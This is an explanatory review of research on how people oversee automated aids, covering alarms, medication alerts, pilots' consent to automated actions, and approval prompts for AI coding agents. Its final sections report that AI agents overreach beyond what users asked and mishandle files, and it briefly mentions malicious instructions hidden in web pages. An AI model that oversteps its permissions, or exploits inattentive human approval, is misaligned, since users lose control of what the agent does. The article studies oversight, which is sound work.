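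Schuler's meta-analysis of 22 later and partly overlapping studies, all of people doing two or more tasks at once, examined instead when people follow an aid without checking and when they look at the evidence first. For every ten-point rise in the share of alarms that were correct, people followed alarms unchecked about seven points more often and checked them about five points less often. When the aid was silent, a ten-point rise in the share of correct silences increased unchecked following and reduced checking by about nine points each. The two behaviours were about equally common when near 70 per cent of alarms, or near 60 per cent of silences, were correct.

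The 2007 line marks the point where an aid becomes better than no aid, while Schuler's marks the point where people follow an aid unchecked more often than they check it. Schuler's result therefore doesn't confirm the earlier figure, even though it appears to. Schuler takes the result as a sign that people check when they should, but an aid that is right 75 per cent of the time is still wrong one time in four. Such an aid may be well worth having, yet an operator who can check it with little effort ought to. The data on checking also come from only three articles for alarms and two for silences. When Schuler used the aid's overall reliability instead, it did not predict how often people checked.

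If people follow an aid steadily more often as its reliability rises, that doesn't prove good judgement either. Schuler describes a common habit called probability matching, in which people follow an aid about as often as it is right. Suppose an aid answers a yes-or-no question correctly 70 per cent of the time, and the operator has no other information. Always following it gives 70 per cent correct answers. Following it 70 per cent of the time and doing the opposite otherwise gives 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58 per cent. The average following rate can hide whether individuals are probability matching, because a mix of people who always follow the aid and people who never do can produce the same rate.

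People can also make too little use of a highly reliable aid. In the experiment reported in *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, the aid had a sensitivity (d′) of 3, so it would be right about 93 per cent of the time if misses and false alarms were equally likely. It also displayed an estimate of its own certainty. People using it performed almost as badly as the least efficient model used for comparison, mainly because they disregarded good advice. Pairs of people combined their judgements considerably better than individuals combined theirs with the aid's. The participants had a simple detection task, whereas operators in the complacency experiments had several tasks at once, so the same person may rely too much on an aid when busy and too little when not.

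### When a careful operator should miss most errors

A falling catch rate, which the experiments above treat as a sign of falling attention, can also have another cause. When errors are rare, a suggestion that looks odd is more likely to be correct. A careful operator then needs stronger evidence before objecting, and so lets a larger share of the errors through.

Signal detection theory gives the size of this effect. Take the drone operator from the earlier sections, and suppose that this person examines every route and has a d′ of 2. The evidence ratio is how much more likely the operator's impression of a route is if the route is bad than if it is sound. An operator who wants to keep the total cost of mistakes as low as possible overrides a route when

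evidence ratio > r / (1 − r) × N / M

where r is the planner's reliability, N the cost of a needless override and M the cost of a missed error. If both mistakes cost the same, N / M is 1 and drops out. At 90 per cent reliability the operator should then override only if the impression is more than nine times as likely to come from a bad route, because sound routes are nine times as common.

The best criterion c, and the catch rate H that goes with it, follow from the threshold on the right-hand side:

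c = ln(threshold) / d′

H = Φ(d′/2 − c)

Here Φ, the inverse of the function z in the last section, turns a number of standard deviations back into a proportion. At 90 per cent reliability, the natural logarithm of 9 is 2.20, so c is 1.10 and H is Φ(−0.10), or 46 per cent. The table gives the results for other cases and the number of mistakes per 1,000 routes.

| Reliability | Cost of a missed error, in needless overrides | Best catch rate | Errors let through | Needless overrides |
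|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 72% | 85 | 54 |
| 90% | 1 | 46% | 54 | 16 |
| 99% | 1 | 10% | 9 | 0.5 |
| 99% | 10 | 44% | 6 | 16 |

As the planner's reliability rises from 70 to 99 per cent, the operator's best catch rate for bad routes falls from 72 to 10 per cent, even though the operator examines every route just as carefully and can tell bad from good just as well. The number of bad routes that get through still falls from 85 to nine, because the planner produces far fewer of them.

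If the operator kept the old threshold when the planner reached 99 per cent, the catch rate would stay at 72 per cent. The operator would catch about six more of the ten bad routes but also reject about 76 more of the 990 sound ones. When both mistakes are equally serious, the extra rejections outweigh the extra catches.

The best catch rate depends on how much harm a bad route does. If a bad route takes the drone into closed airspace and does ten times as much harm as a needless override, the best catch rate at 99 per cent reliability is 44 per cent. An operator who catches only 10 per cent is too reluctant to override, however closely they check the routes. They avoid about 15 needless overrides but let through more than three extra bad routes, which do as much harm as 34 needless overrides.

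An operator also has to know how reliable the planner is. Suppose it is right 90 per cent of the time, but an operator who pays full attention and reasons soundly trusts it too much and believes it is right 99 per cent of the time. If accepting a bad route is as harmful as rejecting a good one, the operator will apply the threshold for the better planner and catch 10 per cent of the errors instead of 46. About 90 bad routes in every 1,000 will then get through instead of 54.

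A low catch rate therefore doesn't show by itself that an operator is complacent, and the full record of decisions may not show it either. A second operator might open one route in ten at random, recognise every bad one among them and approve the rest unseen. With a planner that is 99 per cent reliable, this person also catches 10 per cent of the errors and makes almost no needless overrides. Their record would look the same as that of the careful operator who examined everything, so telling the two apart would require a log of clicks or eye movements.

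The second operator might even be the more sensible one. The calculation leaves out the time spent checking, and the careful operator checks 1,000 routes to stop one bad one. If each check takes a minute and each bad route wastes an hour, the operator spends 1,000 minutes checking to save 60. It therefore makes sense for an operator with other work waiting to leave some of the planner's routes unchecked.

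Participants in Schuler's threat-search experiments made this kind of exchange, giving up some search accuracy to spend more attention on the tracking task. With feedback after each trial, their behaviour moved towards the strategy Schuler had worked out as best for the task, although Schuler cautions that this strategy still needs testing.

Saving attention for other tasks cannot fully explain why operators miss errors, however. In the gauge experiment, the constant and alternating machines made the same number of errors on average, and an ideal operator would have caught the same share from each. People with constant machines caught far fewer, yet did no better on the joystick or fuel tasks. This is much stronger evidence of complacency than a low catch rate alone, because both groups had equally good reason to check the gauges.

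An operator who weighs whether checking is worthwhile should check more when the cost of a miss rises or the machine gets worse. In the table, a tenfold rise in that cost lifts the best catch rate from 10 to 44 per cent. An operator whose checking stays the same despite such changes is probably following a habit. Participants whose computer missed seven drifts in every block watched it no better than those whose computer missed two, so by this test they were doing little weighing.

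## Does the kind of error matter as well as the number of errors?

An alarm can sound when there is no problem (a false alarm) or stay silent when there is one (a miss). Operators respond differently to these errors, so they can supervise two alarms with the same error rate very differently. Some errors are also harder to notice than others, and people often accept the ones that look like good work.

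A single reliability figure doesn't show how many errors are false alarms and how many are misses. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* describes two versions of an aid for spotting mines, which were present in half of the trials. Both versions were right in 83 of 100 trials, but the first made 6 false alarms and 11 misses, while the second made 12 false alarms and 5 misses. A designer can turn one version into the other by changing how much evidence triggers an alarm. In the first version, alarms are right 87 per cent of the time and silence is right 80 per cent of the time, compared with 79 and 88 per cent in the second.

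### Acting on alarms and trusting silence

In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer distinguished compliance (acting on an alarm) from reliance (not checking while the alarm is silent). One example is a cockpit warning of carburettor ice, which can stop an aircraft's engine.

Suppose this warning light always comes on when there is ice, but often comes on when there is none. The pilot learns to check the instruments before acting on it, so compliance falls, which researchers call the "cry wolf" effect. But the pilot can still safely ignore the carburettor while the light is off, so reliance should stay high. If the light instead comes on only when there is ice, but sometimes stays off when there is ice, the pilot should act on the warning at once and keep checking for ice while the light is off.

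For an ideal operator, compliance depends only on how often alarms are right, and reliance only on how often silence is right. People in Schuler's threat-search experiments came fairly close to this. They received feedback after every trial and adjusted their responses to alarms and to silence independently. Students in an earlier experiment, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), adjusted only partly and kept responding to warnings that gave no useful information.

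### Thirty-two errors of each kind

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested whether each kind of error affects only one of the two responses in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006; published in the journal *Human Factors* in 2007). Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while they watched a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to work out the gauge's value, compare it with a permitted range that changed every 30 seconds, and press a key if it was outside the range. The value was out of range in half of the 80 test trials.

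One group had no aid. For the other three, a synthesized voice announced when the gauge left its range. One of these three aids was always right, and the other two were right in 60 per cent of trials. One of those two made 32 false alarms and no misses, while the other missed 32 of the 40 failures and made no false alarms. The experimenters told the students which kind of error to expect, and the screen flashed green or red after each trial to show whether the student's answer was right.

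| Aid | Alarms that were right | Silences that were right | Aid's errors that students overrode | Students' d′ | Response time to a true alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 3.03 | 0.91 s (same trials, no alarm) |
| Perfect | 100% | 100% | – | 3.20 | 0.41 s |
| False alarms | 56% | 100% | 65% | 2.04 | 1.69 s |
| Misses | 100% | 56% | 95% | 2.61 | 0.37 s |

Misses had the predicted effect. Students with the miss-prone aid accepted every true alarm and responded about as fast as those with the perfect aid. They also watched the gauge closely enough when the aid was silent to catch 95 per cent of the failures it missed.

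False alarms had a wider effect. Students whose aid gave false alarms took about four times as long to respond to a true alarm as those with the perfect aid, probably because they checked the gauge first. They still accepted about a third of the false alarms, and they were worse than students with no aid at telling real failures from normal readings (a lower d′).

Their reliance also fell. This aid never missed a failure, so they could have ignored the gauge until they heard the voice. But their joystick control was worse than that of students with the perfect aid, even in trials where the voice stayed silent throughout, which suggests they were checking the gauge anyway. Their tracking error was also higher than the miss group's, but that difference was not statistically significant.

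One explanation is that false alarms are more conspicuous. An operator who checks a false alarm sees that the aid was wrong, but may never notice a miss. Dixon and colleagues suggested that such obvious and annoying errors could lower people's opinion of the whole aid, including when it gives no alarm. *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* (2026), an experiment on avoiding drone collisions, made the two kinds of error equally noticeable and found that they reduced trust by similar amounts. People complied more with the miss-prone aid and relied more on the aid prone to false alarms, as Meyer's distinction predicts.

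The students may also have had a good reason to read the gauge early. The aid prone to false alarms sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, always between 5 and 12 seconds after the start, so they could expect an alarm soon and expect to have to check it. Dixon and colleagues doubted this explanation because the students were slow to respond when the alarm came, but students could have read the gauge early and then checked it again before responding. Few alarms outside the laboratory sound this often, so the effect on reliance may be smaller there.

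However, eye tracking provides some support. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues compared similar aids in a drone simulation. Dixon and colleagues report that frequent false alarms drew the pilots' eyes towards the monitored gauges and away from their other tasks.

### Why a good alarm can be wrong most of the time

The gauge failed in half of the trials, but real problems are usually much rarer. This alone can make most alarms false. Suppose an alarm detects 90 per cent of problems and also sounds in 5 per cent of normal cases. The share of its alarms that are right is

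ph / (ph + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of cases with a problem, h the share of problems that the alarm detects, and f the share of normal cases in which it sounds. The table applies this to 10,000 cases.

| | Problems in 1% of cases | Problems in 10% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 90 | 900 |
| False alarms | 495 | 450 |
| Missed problems | 10 | 100 |
| Alarms that are right | 15% | 67% |
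| Silences that are right | 99.9% | 98.8% |
| Overall reliability | 95.0% | 94.5% |

The same device has almost the same overall reliability in both workplaces, but its alarms are right 15 per cent of the time in one and 67 per cent in the other. When problems are rare, even a small error rate among the many normal cases produces more false alarms than there are problems to find. To make half the alarms right in the first workplace, engineers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 5 per cent of normal cases to about 0.9 per cent without missing any more problems.

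An alarm that is right 15 per cent of the time can still be useful. If problems occur in 1 case in 100, the chance of one is about 1 in 7 when the alarm sounds, which may well justify a check if the problem is serious.

The calculation also shows why a high override rate doesn't prove carelessness. In the first workplace, an operator who judged every alarm correctly would override 85 per cent of them. An operator who dismissed every alarm unread would be right in 85 per cent of those overrides, but would let through all 90 problems that the alarm had detected. To judge an operator, one therefore needs to know how many true alarms the operator acted on, not just the override rate or the share of overrides that were justified.

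### Medication alerts

Hospital prescribing software shows how hard it is to interpret override rates. The software checks each order against the patient's record and displays an alert if it finds a possible problem, such as an allergy or a dangerous combination of drugs. The prescriber can then change the order or override the alert.

*Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of alerts about drug combinations. Prescribers overrode 79.8 per cent of the alerts on average. The share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2 per cent to over 90 per cent, so the override rate alone does not measure how well prescribers judge alerts. Only five of the studies examined patient outcomes.

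Prescribers at one large hospital in Alabama overrode 98.9 per cent of its 101,492 drug allergy alerts from 2023 (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026, *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*).

Many of these overrides were probably justified. Only 9.7 per cent of the alerts were for the exact drug on the patient's allergy list, and the rest were for related drugs. In 70 per cent of cases the patient had already received the prescribed drug, and in 52 per cent of all cases they had received it after staff recorded the allergy. Assuming these patients had tolerated the drug, Masud and colleagues concluded that the hospital might be able to suppress 52 to 70 per cent of the alerts safely.

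But prescribers also seem to override alerts out of habit. A prescriber who weighed each alert should override less often when the hospital has no record of the patient receiving the drug, but the override rate was 98.8 per cent without such a record and 98.9 per cent with one. Even when the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening, prescribers overrode 98.5 per cent of alerts. Doctors told the researchers informally that they often saw false alerts coming and picked a meaningless reason for the override, such as the default option. The study did not measure harm, so we can't tell from it how many of these overrides were mistakes.

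*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examines alerts warning that a patient's genes slow the breakdown of certain painkillers. Prescribers overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts, or 37 per cent. They overrode 60 per cent when the patient had a previous prescription for this type of painkiller, but only 4 per cent when there was none. These prescribers were clearly distinguishing between patients, whether or not previous use was a good reason to override.

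The form of the alert may matter too. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports that in one hospital, 97 per cent of mandatory alerts stopped the prescription, compared with 54 per cent of warnings and 1 per cent of reminders. But the three levels covered different prescribing problems, so the form of the alert may explain only part of the difference.

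False alarms are difficult to count in medication alert systems. *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* found that most alerts were correct in content, but many were not relevant to the patient. An alert can be right about two drugs and still give the doctor no reason to change the order.

An unjustified override doesn't always cause harm either. PSNet's *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017) summarises a review of more than 47,000 overridden alerts in intensive care. The vast majority of the overrides were appropriate and harmless. The reviewers found seven injuries from medication, which were more likely when the override was inappropriate. Masud and colleagues cite later research in which inappropriate overrides carried six times the risk of such injuries.

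### Errors that look foolish and errors that look right

People also judge an error by how easily they think they would have avoided it. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences* cites 2006 work by Madhavan and colleagues for the point that people's dependence on automation may change with how obvious its errors are. If drone-planning software draws a route through a radio mast clearly shown on the map, the operator may start to doubt the software's fuel calculations as well. That doubt may be unwarranted, because a task that is easy for a person can be hard for a machine, and vice versa.

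Short (2026), in *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*, suggests that people may more readily forgive a plausible error, such as four inches of rain after a forecast of three, but this is an expectation, not a finding. Short also points out that the size of an error is a poor guide to its consequences. Suppose a school should close if at least six inches of snow fall. If the forecast is four inches and six fall, the school wrongly stays open. If the forecast is three inches and five fall, the error is just as large, but staying open is still right.

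A first failure can make people more careful, as it did for the students in the life-support study, but only if they notice it. If an operator takes an alarm's silence to mean that nothing is wrong, the alarm may miss several problems while the operator still believes it has never failed.

### Code that passes its checks

The coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, published in October 2026, compared visible and silent errors directly. The 36 programmers had to get each short Python function through automatic checks before handing it in. The code was correct in two tasks, failed the checks in two, and passed them despite a silent defect in two. When the code failed, a comment beside the result explained the problem. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

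These checks produced misses but no false alarms. A failed check always meant a real defect, but half of the programs that passed at first were also defective.

Programmers resolved the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second, or 39 per cent overall. The students with the miss-prone aid caught 95 per cent of the failures it missed. They knew their aid missed failures, found out after each trial whether they had been right, and had a single gauge to check. The programmers got their results only after each round of three tasks and had to work out what might be wrong with the code.

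Participants rated their confidence highly in 79 per cent of the tasks where they missed the defect. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. The sixteen people who resolved one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking almost a point higher, on average, on the one they resolved.

Most of the misses happened even though programmers had checked the work. In 65 of the 71 tasks, they went beyond the required checks. But in 23 tasks they did only generic extra checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. One participant said of the example tests and the automatic checks that "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct".

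A check had to target the right requirement to reveal the defect. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up gym members' charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. A test with a charge and an equal refund would reveal this, because the total should be zero, but a test with a cancelled charge would not. In 35 of the 71 tasks, programmers produced evidence that could reveal the defect. In five of these they misread the evidence, and in four more they recognised the defect but failed to fix it. They resolved the other 26, plus two defects that they found in other ways.

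Some defects were also much harder to fix than others. Nine of 12 people fixed the refund error, but only one of 12 fixed code that wrongly merged two classes when one began just as the other ended. Average confidence was above four out of five for both tasks.

Programmers did extra checks about as often in the second round as in the first, but recognised the defect in 54 per cent of tasks, up from 31 per cent. They had seen their first-round results by then, and one participant said that an unexpected failure suggested there "might be a trap in the questions". Practice may also have helped.

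A visible failure might also have made people more alert, though the evidence is weak. People succeeded on 50 per cent of tasks with silent defects straight after a visible failure, but on 9 per cent (1 of 11) when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues call this only suggestive, because the first figure comes from 12 people and the second from six. The exact 95 per cent confidence intervals are 29 to 71 per cent and under 1 to 41 per cent, and they would be wider if they allowed for most people having contributed two tasks.

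Fading alertness also does not easily explain the pattern. Programmers resolved about 39 per cent of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same round. If a failure makes people more careful for a short time, their success rate should return to about 39 per cent once the effect fades, but it fell to 9 per cent. Chance or harder tasks may account for some of that drop. The difference remained significant after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but only two of the six tasks appeared in both groups. A better test would give many more programmers the same defective task, some straight after a visible failure and others after one or more correct tasks.

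## When operators must approve every suggestion, do they catch the wrong ones?

Operators who must approve every suggestion often miss the wrong ones. In three experiments, people who could refuse each suggestion stopped about 60, 35 and 14 per cent of the wrong ones. Being able to refuse a suggestion helps only if the operator looks at it and can tell that it is wrong.

Pilots still want the power to approve automated actions. In 2000 Wesley Olson and Nadine Sarter published a survey of 206 airline pilots about consent, exception and full automation. The pilots strongly preferred consent, and most often gave control as the reason. About 78 per cent said that automation had surprised them at some point, so they had cause to want a say before it acted.

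The pilots' preference shifted towards management by exception when time pressure was high, when workload was heavy and when the task mattered little. Giving up consent is easy to defend for unimportant tasks. It is harder to defend under time pressure or a heavy workload, because a busy pilot also has less time to notice and undo a wrong action. The pilots may have seen approval requests as extra work for an already busy crew.

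Rejecting a suggestion can take more work than accepting it. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) cites an earlier survey in which more than three quarters of the problems that pilots reported with overriding automation came from reprogramming it, and the rest from taking over by hand. A pilot can accept a suggestion with one press, but may have to tell the computer what to do instead after rejecting one. This extra work favours acceptance regardless of how much the pilot trusts the automation.

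### Eight descents, eight conflicts

In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) tested whether pilots could use consent well by having 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight simulated descents. During each descent, air traffic control sent clearances (instructions such as a new altitude or route). The experimenters planted a different conflict in each descent, and a pilot who spotted it could refuse the proposed action or intervene.

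Olson and Sarter (1999), in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, divided such conflicts into two kinds. In a goal conflict, the clearance itself is bad. It may clash with another restriction on the flight, or it may be impossible, like an instruction to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the clearance is sound, but the automation does less or more than the pilot expects or carries out the clearance in an unwanted way.

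Pilots often missed the conflicts and let the automation proceed. They missed more under time pressure and did particularly badly on implementation conflicts. They were most likely to miss a conflict when the automation did more than they expected.

For example, Olson describes flight computers that delete every altitude restriction stored for the descent when the pilot enters a new landing runway. The designers assumed that a new runway often means landing in the opposite direction, which would make the old restrictions useless. But if the controller only moves the aircraft to a parallel runway, the controller still expects it to meet the restrictions that the computer has erased.

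A pilot who checks this change looks for the new runway, finds it and is satisfied. The check would have exposed a failure to load the runway, but it does not reveal the error in the altitudes, where the pilot had no reason to look. According to Olson, pilots of highly automated aircraft no longer scan all their instruments. They check the readings that should confirm what they expect, so they easily miss an unexpected extra action by the computer.

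Nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page showing one of the errors still missed it. Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, blames the layout, a crowded screen of similar-looking numbers. In summing up the results, Olson also names time pressure, high trust in air traffic control and low trust in automation as causes of poor detection. The experimenters compared text with graphic displays as well, but Olson's summary does not include that choice among the causes.

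The effect of trust in controllers makes sense, since a pilot who trusts them has less reason to question a clearance. The effect of low trust in automation is harder to explain, because a suspicious pilot ought to check more. Perhaps pilots who distrust the automation use it less and so know less about what it will do.

When the system automatically loaded clearances into the flight computer and autopilot, pilots also knew less about the aircraft's current state and were less likely to notice an instruction to "descend" to a higher altitude. When the aircraft then climbed, some tried to diagnose an autopilot fault. Pilots have to read an altitude to type it in but not to approve it, so asking only for approval may remove a check.

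Pilots with 600 to 1,500 hours on the aircraft were the least likely to notice that the automation had mishandled a clearance. Olson suggests that they had forgotten part of their initial training and had not yet gained enough experience to make up for it. The study had only 30 pilots, so this pattern could easily be due to chance. The overall failure to detect conflicts is harder to dismiss, because the pilots were qualified and every descent contained a conflict.

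### Believing the aid over the gauges

The pilots in the descent study had to work out for themselves that something was wrong. In an experiment reported in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), the contradicting evidence was on the screen, and participants knew it was always accurate.

Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, describes the experiment in detail. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, pressed a button when their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and pressed another when a gauge went into its red zone. The eight flights included 100 events that needed attention. Half the students worked unaided. The other half had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned these students that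 the aid could be wrong, though the gauges and map could not.

The aid gave no instruction for six events and a wrong one for another six, for example by reporting that a gauge was in the red zone when it was not. This aid only gave advice, and the student had to carry out each action. But as with automation that needs the operator's consent to act, nothing happened without a human decision.

Students with the aid followed 65 per cent of its wrong instructions. Only one student followed none of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six. On average, the students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that it was right about 82 per cent of the time when the actual figure was about 94 per cent.

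Following a wrong instruction in this way is an error of commission. An error of omission is a failure to act on an event that the aid did not flag. The aided students missed 41 per cent of such events, compared with 3 per cent for the unaided group. Requiring consent does not protect against omissions, because when the aid fails to detect a problem, the operator has no suggestion to approve or reject.

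| Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that it failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 with a wrong instruction | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The unaided score of 6.0 comes from subtracting the other rows from the total.) Over all 100 events, the aided students did better than the unaided students, although people often cite this experiment as evidence that an imperfect aid makes people worse. The aided students gave about 11 more correct responses on the events the aid handled properly and about six fewer on the 12 events where it failed.

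Whether the aid helps overall depends on how often it fails. In this experiment, each event the aid got right added about 0.13 correct responses, and each failure removed about 0.52. If people kept behaving the same way, the aid would stop being helpful overall once it failed in about 20 per cent of events, assuming all mistakes do equal harm. If a wrong instruction can lead someone to shut down a healthy engine, the aid would have to fail much less often.

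Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that virtually all the pilots in one set of simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco shut down an engine after a false fire message, even though the experimenters had reminded them beforehand that five other indications of an engine fire were available. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

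Memory errors may help to hide such lapses, because an operator who misremembers the evidence will believe that the approval was informed. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. The students in the life-support experiment who recalled a normal nitrogen flow made the same kind of mistake.

### One dangerous command among the safe ones

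A pilot approves a handful of clearances in a descent, but a programmer working with a coding agent may face dozens or hundreds of requests in a day. The largest test of how well people handle these requests appears in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), by Anthropic, the AI company that makes the coding agent Claude Code.

The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

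Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused the dangerous command they were shown. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Because there were so many testers, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the overall rate is narrow, at about 12 to 16 per cent. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so we can't tell from this rate how often any one person would refuse.

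The fall during the session also comes from comparing different testers rather than following each one as they tired. Unless the dangerous command appeared at a random point, the testers who had already seen 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest, or whose way of working produced the most requests. They might have done badly at the start as well.

Anthropic had a stake in the result. It published the study while announcing that an automated check would replace most prompts by default, and it reported that this check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. An independent repeat would be useful, though the company's stake is not evidence that the numbers are wrong. Willison (2026), a software developer outside the company, accepted in his commentary *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that people grow tired of confirming actions. He called for independent confirmation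 of Anthropic's separate claims about malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files.

The test environment raises a bigger doubt, because testers had no project of their own to lose and some may have assumed, correctly, that nothing they approved could do any damage. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 115 software practitioners who use AI agents. Of those who answered the questions on permissions, 82 per cent said they were more willing to grant a request in a controlled or isolated environment. Some of the approvals in Anthropic's study may therefore have been sensible in a sandbox, even if they would have been dangerous on a company's database.

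Personal responsibility probably also matters, although it is hard to create in an experiment. Mosier and colleagues tried to make some pilots feel more accountable, but this had no significant effect on performance. However, pilots who reported feeling accountable, regardless of group, checked the automation against other cues more often and made fewer errors. A programmer whose own files are at risk may be more like those pilots than like a paid tester.

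### What a 97 per cent approval rate means

Anthropic's records come from real use rather than an artificial setting, but they are harder to interpret. Users approved 97 per cent of individual permission prompts. Salerno and colleagues cite an earlier figure of 93 per cent for the same product.

Most requests are probably safe, so the approval rate is a poor measure of how often users catch the dangerous ones, just as the override rate was for medication alerts. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, users who approve 97 per cent of requests refuse 30 in 1,000, and the dangerous one may or may not be among them.

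Claude Code can also present a plan for a whole task before starting work. Users rejected 39 per cent of these plans, so they evidently do not approve everything. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely than single commands. That may be right, since a plan is in ordinary language and describes something the user cares about. But users may also reject a plan because they want a different feature or a simpler approach, so the 39 per cent doesn't show how many of the rejected plans contained errors. It also doesn't show how many bad plans users approved.

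Many users had also stopped reviewing every command. By June 2026, 62 per cent had at some time either used the mode that skips permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off. The 97 per cent approval rate excludes actions that no longer triggered a prompt. If users had mostly turned off prompts for routine requests, the remaining requests would be riskier than average, and the approval rate would be more worrying. But the least careful users may have switched prompts off altogether, in which case the rate excludes them.

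### Fewer requests and more errors among them

People without a programming background did much better in an experiment with fewer requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 of them supervised an AI agent through a simulated day of 18 actions involving things like messages, purchases and private data. Seven actions were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for.

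One group approved or refused every action. A second group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. The second group let through 148 of a possible 245 overreach actions, so it stopped 40 per cent. The group that decided on every action stopped about 60 per cent, 20 percentage points more.

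| Experiment | Requests or instructions per person | How many were wrong | Wrong ones that people stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan, approval of every action | 18 | 7 | about 60% |
| Skitka and colleagues | 94 | 6 | 35% |
| Anthropic | Varied; over 50 for some | 1 | 14% |

In the table, the catch rate falls as wrong requests become rarer. Some of this fall is reasonable, since even a careful operator needs stronger evidence to object when errors are rare. But the experiments also differ in other ways. Yan's participants read a description of each action and had no code to write, while the students were steering with a joystick. Whether an action overreaches is also more a matter of opinion than whether a gauge report is false, since some participants may have been glad of an action they hadn't requested. The table therefore can't isolate the effect of rarity, but it is a reason to test that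 effect directly, with the same people doing the same task.

### Habit, haste, poor feedback or lack of knowledge

The usual explanation for careless approval is approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to approval requests as they accumulate. In Salerno and colleagues' survey of programmers, 48 per cent of those asked about permissions said they read requests carefully, 34 per cent skimmed them and 21 per cent approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The real share may be higher, since Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees could describe lapses in their oversight but might not recognise one as it happened.

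However, fatigue within a session explains only a small part of Anthropic's result. Even early on, testers approved about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands. If everyone had done as well as the early group, the catch rate would have been 17 per cent instead of 13.6, preventing only about one miss in 25. Testers who had used such tools before may already have had the habit of approving commands, in which case a fresh session would not restore their attention.

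Yan's results also count against a simple link between the number of prompts and the quality of decisions. The group with standing rules saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, yet it let more overreach through. Its members had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most of the overreach came back to them for a decision, and they approved it. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead, people approved 133 and the rules allowed 15 automatically.

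Reminders to verify do little to stop people from following wrong instructions. In a second experiment in Skitka's report, 144 students worked alone or in pairs with the same kind of flight aid, and for half of the crews the word "Verify" appeared with every instruction. Neither the prompt nor a second crew member changed how many wrong instructions they followed. Telling students that they must verify each instruction had no reliable effect either. Explaining the two kinds of error and how to avoid them helped, but students with that training still followed an average of 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 for those with the ordinary training.

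Haste is a separate cause, which Olson and Sarter tested by varying the time pressure on their pilots. A review cited by Olson found that people in a hurry use less information, or use it more superficially, and tend to settle on one strategy. A coding agent waits for an answer, so the hurry comes from the user. One programmer told Salerno and colleagues that careful approval defeats the purpose of a fast tool "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

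In other cases the operator has time and is paying attention, but the request leaves out information needed to judge it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, found that most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled files. Uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of them, and 80 involved users who had let the agent act without asking. The paper gives the example of a request to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but, if approved, permits whatever code the script contains. Even an operator who read that prompt carefully could not tell from it whether the command was safe.

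Errors can also be hard to spot in long explanations. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, people who reviewed a detailed record of an agent's steps missed small errors that greatly affected the outcome. The record gave them much more information than a one-line command, but like the pilots with their crowded page of numbers, they still had to find the part that mattered.

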